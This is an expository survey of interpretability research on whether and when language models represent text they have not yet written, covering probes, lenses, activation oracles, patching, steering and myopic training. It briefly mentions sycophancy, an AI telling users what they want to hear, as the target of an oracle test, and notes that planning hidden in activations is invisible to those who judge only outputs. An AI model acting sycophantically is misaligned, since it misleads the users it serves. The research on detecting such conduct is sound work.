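# When and where language models update their representations of upcoming text

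## What it means for a model to represent text it has not written

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. Each step only has to supply the next piece, so the procedure does not obviously require looking ahead. Yet models produce couplets that rhyme and essays that stay coherent over pages, and researchers can partly predict words several steps ahead from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, do not yet know how much information about later text the activations carry, at which points in the text they come to carry it, or whether the model uses it. These questions also matter for safety because, as Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?*, anyone who judges a model only by what it writes would be unable to see planning inside its activations.

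### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, and special characters such as the newline. Given tokens x₁ to xᵢ, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary to appear at position i+1. The program running the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

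Modern language models are nearly all transformers, and a common way of describing what happens inside one comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part reads the running vector at a position and adds its own result to it. The running vector is the residual stream. Writing h(ℓ, i) for its value at position i after layer ℓ, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

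h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

The MLP works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads running in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · h(ℓ−1, j), summed over positions j ≤ i

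The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and determine how much position i takes from each position j. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies to position i and in what form. The causal mask restricts j to j ≤ i, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Each activation h(ℓ, i) is identified by its layer and token position, so saying where a model represents a coming rhyme requires giving both. Ma and Rui number positions from the newline after a couplet's first line, which they call position 0, and examine each pair of position and layer separately. Which layers carry information about upcoming text can depend on the position. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated random samples separated by commas. At the commas, even the early layers carried information about samples still to come. At the samples,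 the early and middle layers mostly reflected the current token, and information about later ones appeared only in the later layers.

### What an update can be

The causal mask has a consequence that ordinary talk of a model "changing its plan" tends to hide. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the model's output at position i as a function of x₁ to xᵢ alone. The same holds for every activation on the way to that output: the starting vector depends only on the token at that position, and each layer adds only terms that it computes from positions up to i. So when the model appends a new token, all the activations at earlier positions stay exactly as they were. (It makes no difference whether the software keeps the old values or computes them afresh, since they come out the same.)

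An update can then only be a difference between what successive positions represent about the same upcoming text. Suppose the activation at the end of a line of verse represents "rabbit" as the likely ending of the next line, but the model then samples words that suit "habit" better. The earlier activation still represents "rabbit" for the rest of the text, and every later position can attend to it. Newer positions may represent "habit" instead, and attention may give them more weight. Within a single position, however, a later layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

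With the model's weights fixed, the activation h(ℓ, i) is a deterministic function of the tokens up to i, so it can hold no information about the future that those tokens do not already hold. Anyone with the tokens, the weights and enough computing power could predict the continuation at least as well without reading the activation. A successful reading can still be evidence that the model has already done part of the computation that leads from the context to the continuation, and has left the result in a form that is easy to extract. This inference is a little risky, because the method of reading may have done some of that computation itself.

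Randomness also limits how much a model can represent of text it has not written. The model's computation at position i produces probabilities, and the token is sampled from them afterwards. Some experiments always take the most probable token, so the context determines the whole continuation, though no activation need contain it yet. Under ordinary sampling, even the full context leaves much of the continuation undetermined. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, write the next paragraph of a text a second time from the same context, with fairly little randomness. The new paragraph was at least in a related domain to the original in 99% of cases, but only 79% shared details with some supporting facts. An activation can therefore represent at most a range of possible continuations, in which some properties, such as the subject, vary much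 less than others.

### Three definitions of planning

Whether any of this counts as "planning" depends on the definition, and researchers in this area use at least three, which we can compare using one couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, writing most of the line before selecting a rhyme for the last word, or it could have selected "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it. Lindsey and colleagues broke the activations down into features, components that each tend to represent one recognisable concept, and found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, before the second line had begun.

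Pochinkov and colleagues use the most permissive definition, under which a model plans at a given scale (a word, a paragraph, a document) if content at that scale can be decoded from its activations before the model generates it. To test the couplet this way, one would train a decoder on newline activations from many couplets and check whether it predicts "rabbit", or at least the right rhyme sound, better than a guess made without the activation. If it does, the couplet counts as planned, even if nothing later in the line depends on the newline activation.

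Pochinkov and colleagues concede that a complex enough decoder may infer a plan that is not there from information that merely correlates with it, and that a failed decoding may only mean the decoder was not good enough. The first problem is serious for rhyme, because attention can copy "grab it" to the newline, and a decoder that has learned which English words rhyme could get from there to "rabbit" by itself. Ma and Rui similarly caution that their own decoding results may reflect rhyme information that accumulates passively at the newline and that no later computation uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make a more general objection. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a decoder could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

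Future words may also be readable when the model computes nothing specifically for them. Wu and colleagues distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes something now only because it will help with later tokens, from breadcrumbs, where whatever helps with the present token happens to help with later ones too. For predictions a few tokens ahead in Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) favours the breadcrumbs explanation. If this is right, decoding often succeeds because predicting neighbouring tokens requires similar information.

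Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *What's the Plan?*, splitting planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later goal word. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the words in between. Planning is implicit when the representation is in the activations rather than the visible text. It is successful when both the representation has a causal effect on the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely.

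For the couplet, this means two tests. The first is to change the activation at the end of line one so that it represents a different rhyme, and check whether line two ends differently. The second is to delete line one, give the model only "His hunger was like a starving", and check whether it still produces a word that rhymes with "grab it" more often than chance. Without line one there is no rhyme to satisfy, so if the model still often writes "rabbit", the intermediate words must be leading to it.

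Hanna and Ameisen's definition is the strictest, and it places both demands on a single representation of a word or concept t. That representation must cause the model to output t at least two tokens later, and also to output a context that "licenses" t, meaning one in which t fits. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as early as the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The example still fails the definition because the representation does not cause the word in between, "is", which a model can predict without knowing the capital.

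The "rabbit" features do seem to represent text the model has not yet written. They promote the last word, and they also promote a group of features that typically precede phrases like "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. This evidence comes from one couplet in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not say whether their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

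The second demand is necessary because a memory of earlier text can meet the first as well as a plan can. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models write most of a couplet's second line with little planning and then, near its end, attend back to rhyme features at the end of the first line. Changing those features changes the final rhyme, so they are a cause of later text. But changing them is close to changing how the first line ended, which would also redirect a model that was only improvising. We can distinguish the two cases by the words in between, which we would not expect an improvising model to adjust.

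Maar and colleagues state nearly the same requirements for planning as Hanna and Ameisen, but the two groups reach different conclusions. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which start at one billion parameters and include Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan far ahead in couplets. The difference is partly due to their tests. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence of backward planning if the truncated second line leads to the right rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen steer the model towards a new rhyme and check whether the line it then writes suits that rhyme better than the original line did, which is a harder test to pass.

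A representation of upcoming text is any information in an activation about text the model has not yet produced, whether or not the model uses it. A plan is a representation of upcoming text that causes the later text. Much of what Pochinkov and colleagues call planning may be only representation by these definitions, because decoding alone cannot show that the information causes the later text.

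### Three accounts of timing

None of the definitions says when a representation of upcoming text should appear. There are three broad possibilities.

A model may settle the content of its response at the start, so that the activations around the end of the prompt already represent an outline and later positions mostly follow it. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to obey length instructions, tests part of this idea by trying to predict a response's final length from the activation at its first generated token. It reports that the length signal emerges mainly from around layer 10. Length may be easier to predict this early than other properties of the response, because the prompt often implies it.

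The model may instead update this content at boundaries, forming information about each line or paragraph at the token that ends the previous one. Pochinkov and colleagues lean toward this view. They describe the model as forming its plans "just-in-time", because information about the next paragraph's topic becomes prominent at the paragraph break and is barely detectable before it.

The third possibility is that no plan persists, and the model recomputes its expectations from the context at each position. The look-ahead in *False First Steps* fits this fairly well, because it fades quickly with distance and strengthens as more of the model's own output accumulates in the context. The couplet mechanism in Qwen3 also fits fairly well, because it retrieves the rhyme shortly before the model has to write it.

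These accounts predict different results when we measure how well a decoder can read one piece of later content, such as the topic of the third paragraph, at every position from the prompt onwards. If the model settles the topic at the start, decoding accuracy should be high from the first token. If it renews its representation at boundaries, accuracy should jump at the break before paragraph three. If it keeps recomputing the representation, accuracy should change wherever the text gives new evidence about what is coming. The accounts also predict different effects from replacing an activation. On the first account, replacing one at the start should redirect the whole response. On the second, replacing one at a boundary should redirect the next unit. On the third, the effect of a change at a single position should tend to fade, because later positions can use the unaltered context around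 it.

The second and third accounts are hard to tell apart. A paragraph break is strong evidence about what comes next, and once it is in the context, predicting the next token means predicting how the new paragraph opens. Even a model that recomputed everything at every token would therefore show a jump in decodability at the break, so the jump is compatible with both accounts. Only an intervention at the boundary can show whether the later text depends on the representation formed there. Different accounts could also hold for different properties of the same response. A model could have the length and general subject in place at the first token, settle the topic of each paragraph at the break before it, and leave the exact wording open until it samples each token.

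## How activations are decoded, compared and replaced

To test the three accounts of timing, we need to know what the activation at each position represents and whether the later text depends on it. Researchers decode an activation or compare it with others to learn what it represents. They then replace it while the model runs to see whether the later text changes. Replacement takes a lot of work because every combination of position and layer needs its own new completions, so researchers usually decode first.

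### Linear probes

The simplest decoder is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position, and pairs it with a label taken from the later text, such as the word k tokens ahead. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b convert the activation into one score per possible label. Training adjusts W and b to make the true labels probable, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The output that matters is the probe's accuracy on texts it did not see in training. For a number, such as the length of a response, the researcher leaves out the softmax and fits a linear regression.

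A linear probe can do little computation, but it can still memorise its training data. Ma and Rui's probes choose among all the tokens in a model's vocabulary, so for Qwen3-32B the matrix W is 151,936 by 5,120, or about 778 million entries. They trained the rhyme probes on only 1,000 couplets, which probes of this size could memorise, so they report accuracy on 200 other couplets. That accuracy could still be too high if the whole dataset shares some quirk, which is a real possibility because a language model wrote the first lines.

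A probe's accuracy also means little without a cruder predictor to compare it with. For ordinary text, Ma and Rui use a unigram baseline, which predicts from token frequencies alone. Probes can also be compared with ones trained on a copy of the model with random weights. In a small exploratory project, researchers trained probes to recognise a passage's genre from its average activation in Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model. The best probes reached F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 98% on one dataset and 71% on another. Probes on the random copy did worse but still beat chance, and the team found the gap surprisingly small. A model with random weights has learned nothing about genre, so those probes must have relied on traces of the words themselves. The team concluded that its probes drew more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

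### Decoding with the model's own parts

Other decoders reuse the model and need little or no training. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's last step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information in different coordinates from the last layer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, corrects for this with what it calls the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change to the activation at position t and layer ℓ would change the final-layer vector at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position. The researchers averaged these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts:

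J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts. Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The lens can pick up upcoming words. Given "The soldier marched into the night," as the first line of a couplet, it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." But it can also list words the model is not about to write. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list in several layers partway through the word "crookedly". Averaging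 over later positions also discards information about when a word would come. The basic lens covers only words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Another approach is to transplant activations. The researcher saves the activations at one token, starts a new run on an almost empty prompt, replaces the activations at a placeholder token with the saved ones, and lets the model generate text. Patchscopes is a well-known framework for such transplants, and Pochinkov and colleagues use a version of it on paragraph breaks. This requires no probe, so it avoids errors that come from a probe's training data. However, the model is so good at continuing text that it can invent a likely next paragraph even if the activations represent only the subject of the current one. The decoded text may also lack details, such as a name, that the model would have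 looked up later in the original context, because later positions in the new run can't attend to that context.

Researchers can also decode an activation through a text embedding, a vector that summarises a passage so that similar passages get similar vectors. They train a linear map to predict the embedding of the passage that follows from the activation, and a separate decoder turns the predicted embedding into words. The other decoder of Pochinkov and colleagues works this way. Because the decoder produces readable text even from a bad prediction, readable output is not evidence that the activation contained information about the passage. It helps to embed and decode the true passage as well, which shows how much detail the embedding itself loses.

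### Decoders that answer in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given a question q and the activations H that the model under study computed for some text, it generates an answer y with probability O(y | q, H). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of trained additions to its weights, and each activation goes into a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. The examples came from LatentQA (a set of questions and answers about activations), yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task of predicting the tokens before or after a stretch of activations.

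In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with using oracles trained on that last exercise to study upcoming text. The activations came from ordinary web pages, and predicting how a web page continues mostly requires knowing what it has said so far. An oracle can therefore learn to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. They call this text inversion.

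To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues changed the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Using text the model had written, instead of web pages, for the token-prediction exercise raised the score only to 0.274. I would not assume that the new questions prevent text inversion, because another language model judged which of them could be answered from the text.

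Another experiment compared an oracle with Qwen3-8B as a reader of the text. Both were asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. This suggests that the oracle got information from the activations that Qwen3-8B did not get from the text, though a stronger reader might have.

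Oracles' free-text answers are hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the answers were too generic to verify. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers helps filter out invented details. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on, but this left only 19.4% of the items answered. Agreement does not help against text inversion, because all ten samples can make the same inference from the same reconstructed text.

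Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions and answers. They train two copies of the model together. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

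so a description is good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 on the "grab it" couplet, the description at the newline mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit" as likely endings. It also contained a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Such inventions are possible because training scores the description as a whole, so a false detail can survive if the reconstruction is still close. The verbalizer also begins its training by imitating summaries of the preceding text, so a forecast in its description may not have been in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly read the descriptions for themes and found claims more reliable when they recurred at several adjacent tokens. The amount of computation required is another obstacle to studying timing. According to Anthropic's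 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the method generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply at every token of a long transcript.

### A step, a ramp and a baseline

Suppose we want to know when a model starts to represent the topic of its next paragraph. There are four possible topics, so chance accuracy is 25%. We test a probe on 1,000 texts at ten positions, where position 0 is the paragraph break. The figures below are invented and given as percentages.

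| Position | Probe, step | Probe, ramp | Text-only baseline, level | Text-only baseline, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 31 | 30 | 70 | 29 |
| −5 | 30 | 34 | 70 | 34 |
| −4 | 31 | 39 | 70 | 38 |
| −3 | 32 | 43 | 70 | 43 |
| −2 | 31 | 48 | 70 | 47 |
| −1 | 32 | 52 | 70 | 52 |
| 0 | 70 | 57 | 70 | 56 |
| 1 | 71 | 61 | 71 | 61 |
| 2 | 72 | 66 | 72 | 65 |
| 3 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 70 |

From the probes alone, we might interpret the step as a model forming its representation of the next paragraph at the break, and the ramp as a model developing it gradually. We can then compare the probes with a baseline that predicts the topic from the preceding text, without using any activations.

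Suppose the baseline also rises in the ramp case and stays within one point of the probe, which is less than the sampling error of about three points for 1,000 texts. The simplest explanation is that the old paragraph leads gradually into the new topic, and the probe picks up the same clues that the baseline finds in the words. The ramp would then reflect how the text is written and may not be evidence of anything about the model.

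In the step case, the baseline might already be at 70% six tokens before the break, for example if the prompt listed the topics in order. The topic would then have been predictable before the break, but the probe could read it from the activation only at the break. This would fit a model that looks up the next item in the prompt when it reaches the break. Patching could test whether the new paragraph depends on the result of that lookup.

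The step would be more impressive if the baseline stayed near 31% through position 0. Decoding the activation at the break would then score 39 points higher than the baseline, which uses only the words. But the preceding tokens determine the activation, so a better baseline could always close the gap. A demanding baseline would sample many continuations of each text from the same model and count their topics. Pochinkov and colleagues instead use the cheat-k baseline, in which a model receives the first k tokens of the true paragraph and writes the rest.

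Averaging over texts can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If the probe's accuracy jumps at position −4 in some texts, at 0 in others and at 2 in the rest, the average will appear to rise gradually, even though accuracy doesn't do so in any single text. Plotting individual texts before concluding that a change is gradual helps avoid this mistake.

### Why a successful decoder may be inferring the future

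In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gives three explanations for why a decoder might recover a possible continuation from an activation. The activation may encode facts about the situation from which the continuation follows, the model may have worked the continuation out while processing the text, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct it. All three can be true at once, and the decoder's accuracy alone cannot show which are. In the "grab it" couplet, a decoder might recover the rhyme because the activation encodes the sound that ended the first line, because the model had already selected a rhyme, or because the decoder itself has learned which words rhyme.

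Sion's experiments concern the path a model rejected rather than text it is about to write, but here too a decoder's work can be mistaken for the model's. The model, Gemma-4-31B, read the rules of a small graph with two opening moves, A and B, each leading along its own path to a reward, and had to output the better move. Sion tested whether a probe could identify, just before the answer, a state on the path the model was about to reject. The original target was the end of that path. In all 300 pilot puzzles, this was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it every time by searching for the smallest number.

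Sion changed the target to the second state along the rejected path and fixed the analysis in advance. The probe succeeded on a pair only if it was right on both of two related versions of a puzzle. It did so in 2.0% of 293 pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from random guessing among six candidates. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. An activation probe that scored 15% would therefore have looked like a discovery if compared only with chance, despite doing worse than this baseline.

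In later exploratory work, Sion gave the probe the activations from the points where the prompt mentions each candidate, which raised its score on the rejected state to about 69%. But the graph had only two states at that depth, one on each path, so a decoder could score well by identifying the state on the chosen path and naming the other. A control that did this scored 82%.

The repair used the causal mask, which prevents later text from affecting earlier activations. Sion built pairs of puzzles that differed only in which of two candidate states continued the rejected path to a reward, and put the differing rules after the mentions of both candidates. The candidates' activations were therefore identical within each pair. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer for both puzzles in a pair and be right half the time. The probe, which also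 used the activation just before the answer, scored 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance. It scored 70.3% when the differing rules came before the candidates, so the result depended on where those rules appeared in the prompt.

We can use the same design on upcoming text. If two prompts require different continuations but are identical in everything a given shortcut could use, a decoder that tells them apart is not using that shortcut, though it may be using another one.

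### Why a failed decoder does not prove absence

Sion's probe would have failed whether or not the activation contained the answer, because it represented the candidates by vectors taken out of context. In follow-up checks, it could not reliably identify even states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The 2.0% result is therefore not evidence that the model failed to represent the rejected path.

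This is why a decoder needs a positive control, something it should certainly be able to read. In Sion's later design, the decoder's control task was to identify which of twelve candidate states the chosen action leads to. Accuracy rose from 39% to 62% to 75% as the training set grew from about 218 to 421 to 852 puzzles, and reached 89% in a larger run. Anyone who had stopped at 218 puzzles could have concluded that the activations barely contained this information. Sion took the 52.1% seriously only after the decoder passed this control, and then only as a result about this kind of probe in this kind of puzzle.

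On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right only 50% of the time, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Comparing the scores it gave to the tokens "Yes" and "No" separated the cases quite well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. This means that a case that deserved "Yes" got a higher relative score for "Yes" than one that deserved "No" about 83% of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, accordingly distinguishes whether an activation represents something from whether an oracle can report it.

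### Comparing activations

Comparison does not require us to decide in advance what to look for. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 if two activations point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To look for boundaries, a researcher computes it for neighbouring tokens at one layer and cuts the text wherever the similarity falls below a threshold.

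The exploratory project that probed for genre also used an algorithm that grouped tokens into segments as it moved through a text. The team judged the segments meaningful, though the best way to divide a text depended on how broad the segments were supposed to be. They gave no figure for how often the segment boundaries matched paragraph breaks. They also saw attention patterns that seemed to follow paragraphs, but looked at only about two texts. I think these results justify a proper study, but they are very weak evidence about where models update their representations.

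Even if drops in similarity matched paragraph breaks perfectly, we could not tell from them whether the change in activations concerned text the model had already processed or text still to come. The activation at a double newline differs from its neighbours partly because the token is different, and the tokens after it differ because the text has changed subject.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. *Verbalizable Representations* splits the vector for a concept into a part built from a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part holds only 6–7% of the variance, yet swapping one concept for another in that part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped at the same strength. Two vectors that differ only in a part holding 6% of their squared length, and are perpendicular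 in that part, still have a cosine similarity of 0.94. A model could therefore switch from one planned word to another while the similarity stayed above any sensible threshold.

The project tried a more direct approach to predicting the future by training networks to predict later activations. The networks received the activations of 100 tokens and predicted either the activation at token 120 or an aggregate of those between tokens 100 and 120. The predictions barely varied from one text to the next. When the team predicted sentence embeddings instead, a more complex network had a lower error than a simple one, but the match between its predictions and their own texts was less visible. This is a common problem in predicting vectors, because when the target is uncertain, a network can reduce its squared error by predicting something near the average. A low error therefore does not show that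 the network can distinguish one continuation from another.

Differences of means are more targeted. The researcher collects activations from two sets of texts, say couplets with one rhyme and couplets with another, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean(h in set A) − mean(h in set B)

Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single texts but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including those the researcher didn't have in mind. For example, if two sets of couplets differ in the rhyme of their second lines, they also differ in the rhyme of their first lines, so v mixes the upcoming rhyme with the one already written. v can be used as a decoder, by scoring a new activation h as h · v, but it is more often used for steering.

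### Replacing activations

Activation patching needs two prompts that should lead to different text. Ma and Rui use, for example, a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They run the model on the "fear" version and save the activation h′ at one layer and position. Then they run it on the "fright" version, make the substitution

h(ℓ, i) ← h′(ℓ, i)

and let the model finish the couplet. The output is the share of completions that rhyme with "fear". One patched run ended in "and hoped that someone would appear."

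Overwriting an activation could change the output merely by disrupting the model, so Ma and Rui ran two controls at the first line's last word. In one, they replaced the activation with zeros, and in the other, with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both controls produced the new rhyme at rates near zero, while true patching reached 96% in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B at the best layer. Their main experiments used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. Because completions of the same prompt resemble each other, Ma and Rui estimated uncertainty by treating each pair, rather than each completion, as the unit, which made their intervals wide.

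Patching also has limits. It replaces everything the activation represents, including any information about earlier text. It can have no effect even when the model normally uses the activation, because the model can recover the original information from other positions. As Ma and Rui concede about their own results, a representation might influence the model when researchers insert it but not during an ordinary run.

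Steering adds a direction instead of replacing the whole activation:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Ma and Rui used α = 1.5 and took v from the differences of means between ten rhyme sounds, with 100 prompts for each. This gave the same overall picture as patching but needed far more data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained their direction by editing the description of the newline in the "grab it" couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference at the newline made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, though steering worked only about half the time and some completions were odd. Because they also changed "carrots", the direction may have altered what the newline represented about the first line as well as the second.

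A finer edit exchanges two concepts and leaves the rest alone. *Verbalizable Representations* takes the lens directions for two words as the columns of a matrix V, measures how much of each is present, c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), and swaps the two amounts:

h ← h + V(swap(c) − c)

As a made-up example, if c were (3, 0.5), it would become (0.5, 3). Swapping "fight" for "light" in the soldier couplet changed its ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The change to "morning" matters most because that word comes before the rhyme. However, the researchers applied the swap at every position, so this example cannot show where the plan was stored. "Morning" also goes so naturally with "light" that the inserted direction might have promoted it by association.

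Researchers can also hold part of an activation fixed. In the concept-exchange experiment, the remainder outside the lens directions had a small separate effect. This effect vanished when the researchers repeated the exchange while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run. This suggests that the remainder worked only by changing those coordinates in later layers.

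None of these edits shows by what route information travels from one position to another. Path patching does, in two runs. Suppose we suspect that certain attention heads carry the rhyme from the last word of a line, at position i, to the newline, at position j. In the first run, we patch the activation at i and save what each suspected head then outputs at j. In the second, we leave the activation at i alone and substitute only the saved outputs:

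output of head s at j ← its output at j when i was patched, for each suspected head s

If replacing the outputs of a set of attention heads changes the rhyme, those heads can carry information about it from position i to position j. Ma and Rui traced this route in Gemma-3-27B to five heads. Replacing heads one at a time had shown no measurable effect, but such tests can miss every head involved when several carry the same information. As a control, they replaced the outputs of randomly chosen heads, which had no effect.

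## How many tokens ahead one activation can predict

A language model is trained to predict the next token, but its activations can also contain information about the tokens after that. Later positions can attend to earlier activations, so training can reward a model for storing something at one position that only a later position needs.

### Why training can reward looking ahead

During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and a loss ℓⱼ measures how badly it did at position j. Training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the sum of these losses. The same weights operate at every position, but we can work out separately how their use at each position affects each loss. Writing θᵢ for the weights as used at position i, the gradient of the total loss is

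∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the model's prediction of the token right after position i. The terms with j > i, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, change what the model computes at position i so that it predicts better at later positions. Suppose a biography gives a date of birth and, forty tokens later, the person's age at some event. If a computation at the date makes the age easier to predict, the off-diagonal terms push the weights towards doing that computation at the date, even if it doesn't help predict the word after the date.

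This would be pre-caching. With breadcrumbs, later positions need the same features as the present prediction, so the model can help them without making that prediction worse. A probe can succeed in either case, so to tell them apart we need to know how well a model would do if training never rewarded it for helping later positions.

### Training without the reward

Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without the off-diagonal terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model still attends to earlier positions, but the loss at position j cannot change how the model computes the activations at those positions. It can only change how position j reads and uses them. The cost of this restriction is the myopia gap:

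myopia gap = loss of the myopic model − loss of the ordinary model

A small gap means that a model can do nearly as well without pre-caching.

They first tried an artificial task that rewards pre-caching heavily. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

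Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n never helps with yₙ, because the sum covers only earlier positions. But the models had just two layers, and the task is much easier if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, so that the second only has to add ten of them. When p is small, most of these sines are never needed, because the switch stays off for the next ten positions. The table gives the losses divided by p and the share of sines not needed at any later position, (1 − p)¹⁰.

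| p | Sines never needed | Ordinary model | Myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs 0 would score 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. The ordinary model did well even when 90% of the sines went unused. Linear probes also found sin(10xₙ) in its activations after the first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. The probe result is therefore unusually clear evidence that the model computed the sine for later use.

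On ordinary text the gap was far smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from context, even though its training did not reward pre-caching. It predicted slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage and fell behind as the context grew, as we would expect if pre-caching makes the ordinary model's current predictions slightly worse and its later ones better.

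That sacrifice seems tiny. In another run, a new model received its past activations from the trained ordinary model, so its own activations only had to help predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

Wu and colleagues also tested the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size, which complicates the case for breadcrumbs. They started these runs from trained checkpoints because their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model could adapt to the new rule in one pass over 10 million short passages. Still, the largest of these models is only about a tenth the size of Gemma-3-27B, so we can infer little about models of that size from the small gap in GPT-2.

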